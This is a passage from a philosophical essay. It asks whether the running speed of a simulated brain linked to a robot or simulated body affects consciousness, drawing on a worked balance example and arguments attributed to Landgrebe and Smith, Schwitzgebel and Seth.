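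lean in degrees = cosh(3.13 × time in seconds)

Cosh starts at 1 and grows slowly at first, then very fast. If the simulated brain takes 100 simulated milliseconds to correct a lean, the outcome depends on the simulation's real-time factor.

| Real-time factor | Physical time before the correction | Lean by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25 ms | 1.00° |
| 1 | 100 ms | 1.05° |
| 10 | 1 second | 11° |
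| 20 | 2 seconds | The body has already fallen |

The simulation mustn't run ahead of the body either. At a factor of 0.25, the program computes each simulated millisecond in a quarter of a physical millisecond, then has to wait for new signals from the body's sensors. The body sets the average rate, but the processor works in short bursts and can update the neurons within each burst in any convenient order. A pause that would make no difference within an isolated simulation could make the body fall over.

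Physical coincidence also matters when the computer controls a body. If the robot can keep its balance only when two motors pull within 3 milliseconds of each other, equal stored phases aren't enough, because the motors respond to electrical signals, not to numbers in memory. But the timing requirement applies only to the signals that reach the motors, so the program can calculate the two commands one after the other and release them together.

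Campero and colleagues describe an argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that digital consciousness is impossible because consciousness depends on chaotic interactions among brain, body and world, which a computer can only approximate. Small errors grow in a chaotic system, so an approximate simulation soon departs from the original. However, a computer connected to a real body doesn't have to simulate the body or the world. It may also not have to follow the exact course a particular brain would have taken, since a slightly different sequence of neural events could still be normal for that brain.

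Another possibility is that computers will never be good enough at acting in the world. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel considers a form of biological naturalism on which ordinary computers can't do what conscious animals do. If frogs are conscious, its defenders have to claim that no such computer could ever match a frog. Schwitzgebel grants that computers aren't yet particularly good at real-time behaviour in a complex world, but thinks the trend makes the claim risky.

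It is less clear that a body would affect whether the simulated brain is conscious. People have vivid experiences in dreams, when they respond little to the outside world and most of their muscles are paralysed, so consciousness doesn't seem to require timely interaction with one's surroundings at every moment. Seth could point out that a dreaming brain still helps to regulate the heart and lungs, and argue that this is the interaction that matters. Testing that suggestion would require a brain that had experiences while it regulated nothing.

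If engineers replaced the robot with a simulated body, the simulation would again run the same way at any overall speed. Anyone who thinks physical timing matters only because it keeps the body from falling would then have no reason to think that slowing the brain and body together changes experience. Seth would object that a simulated body isn't alive and that its simulated brain keeps nothing alive, but that objection applies at any speed.
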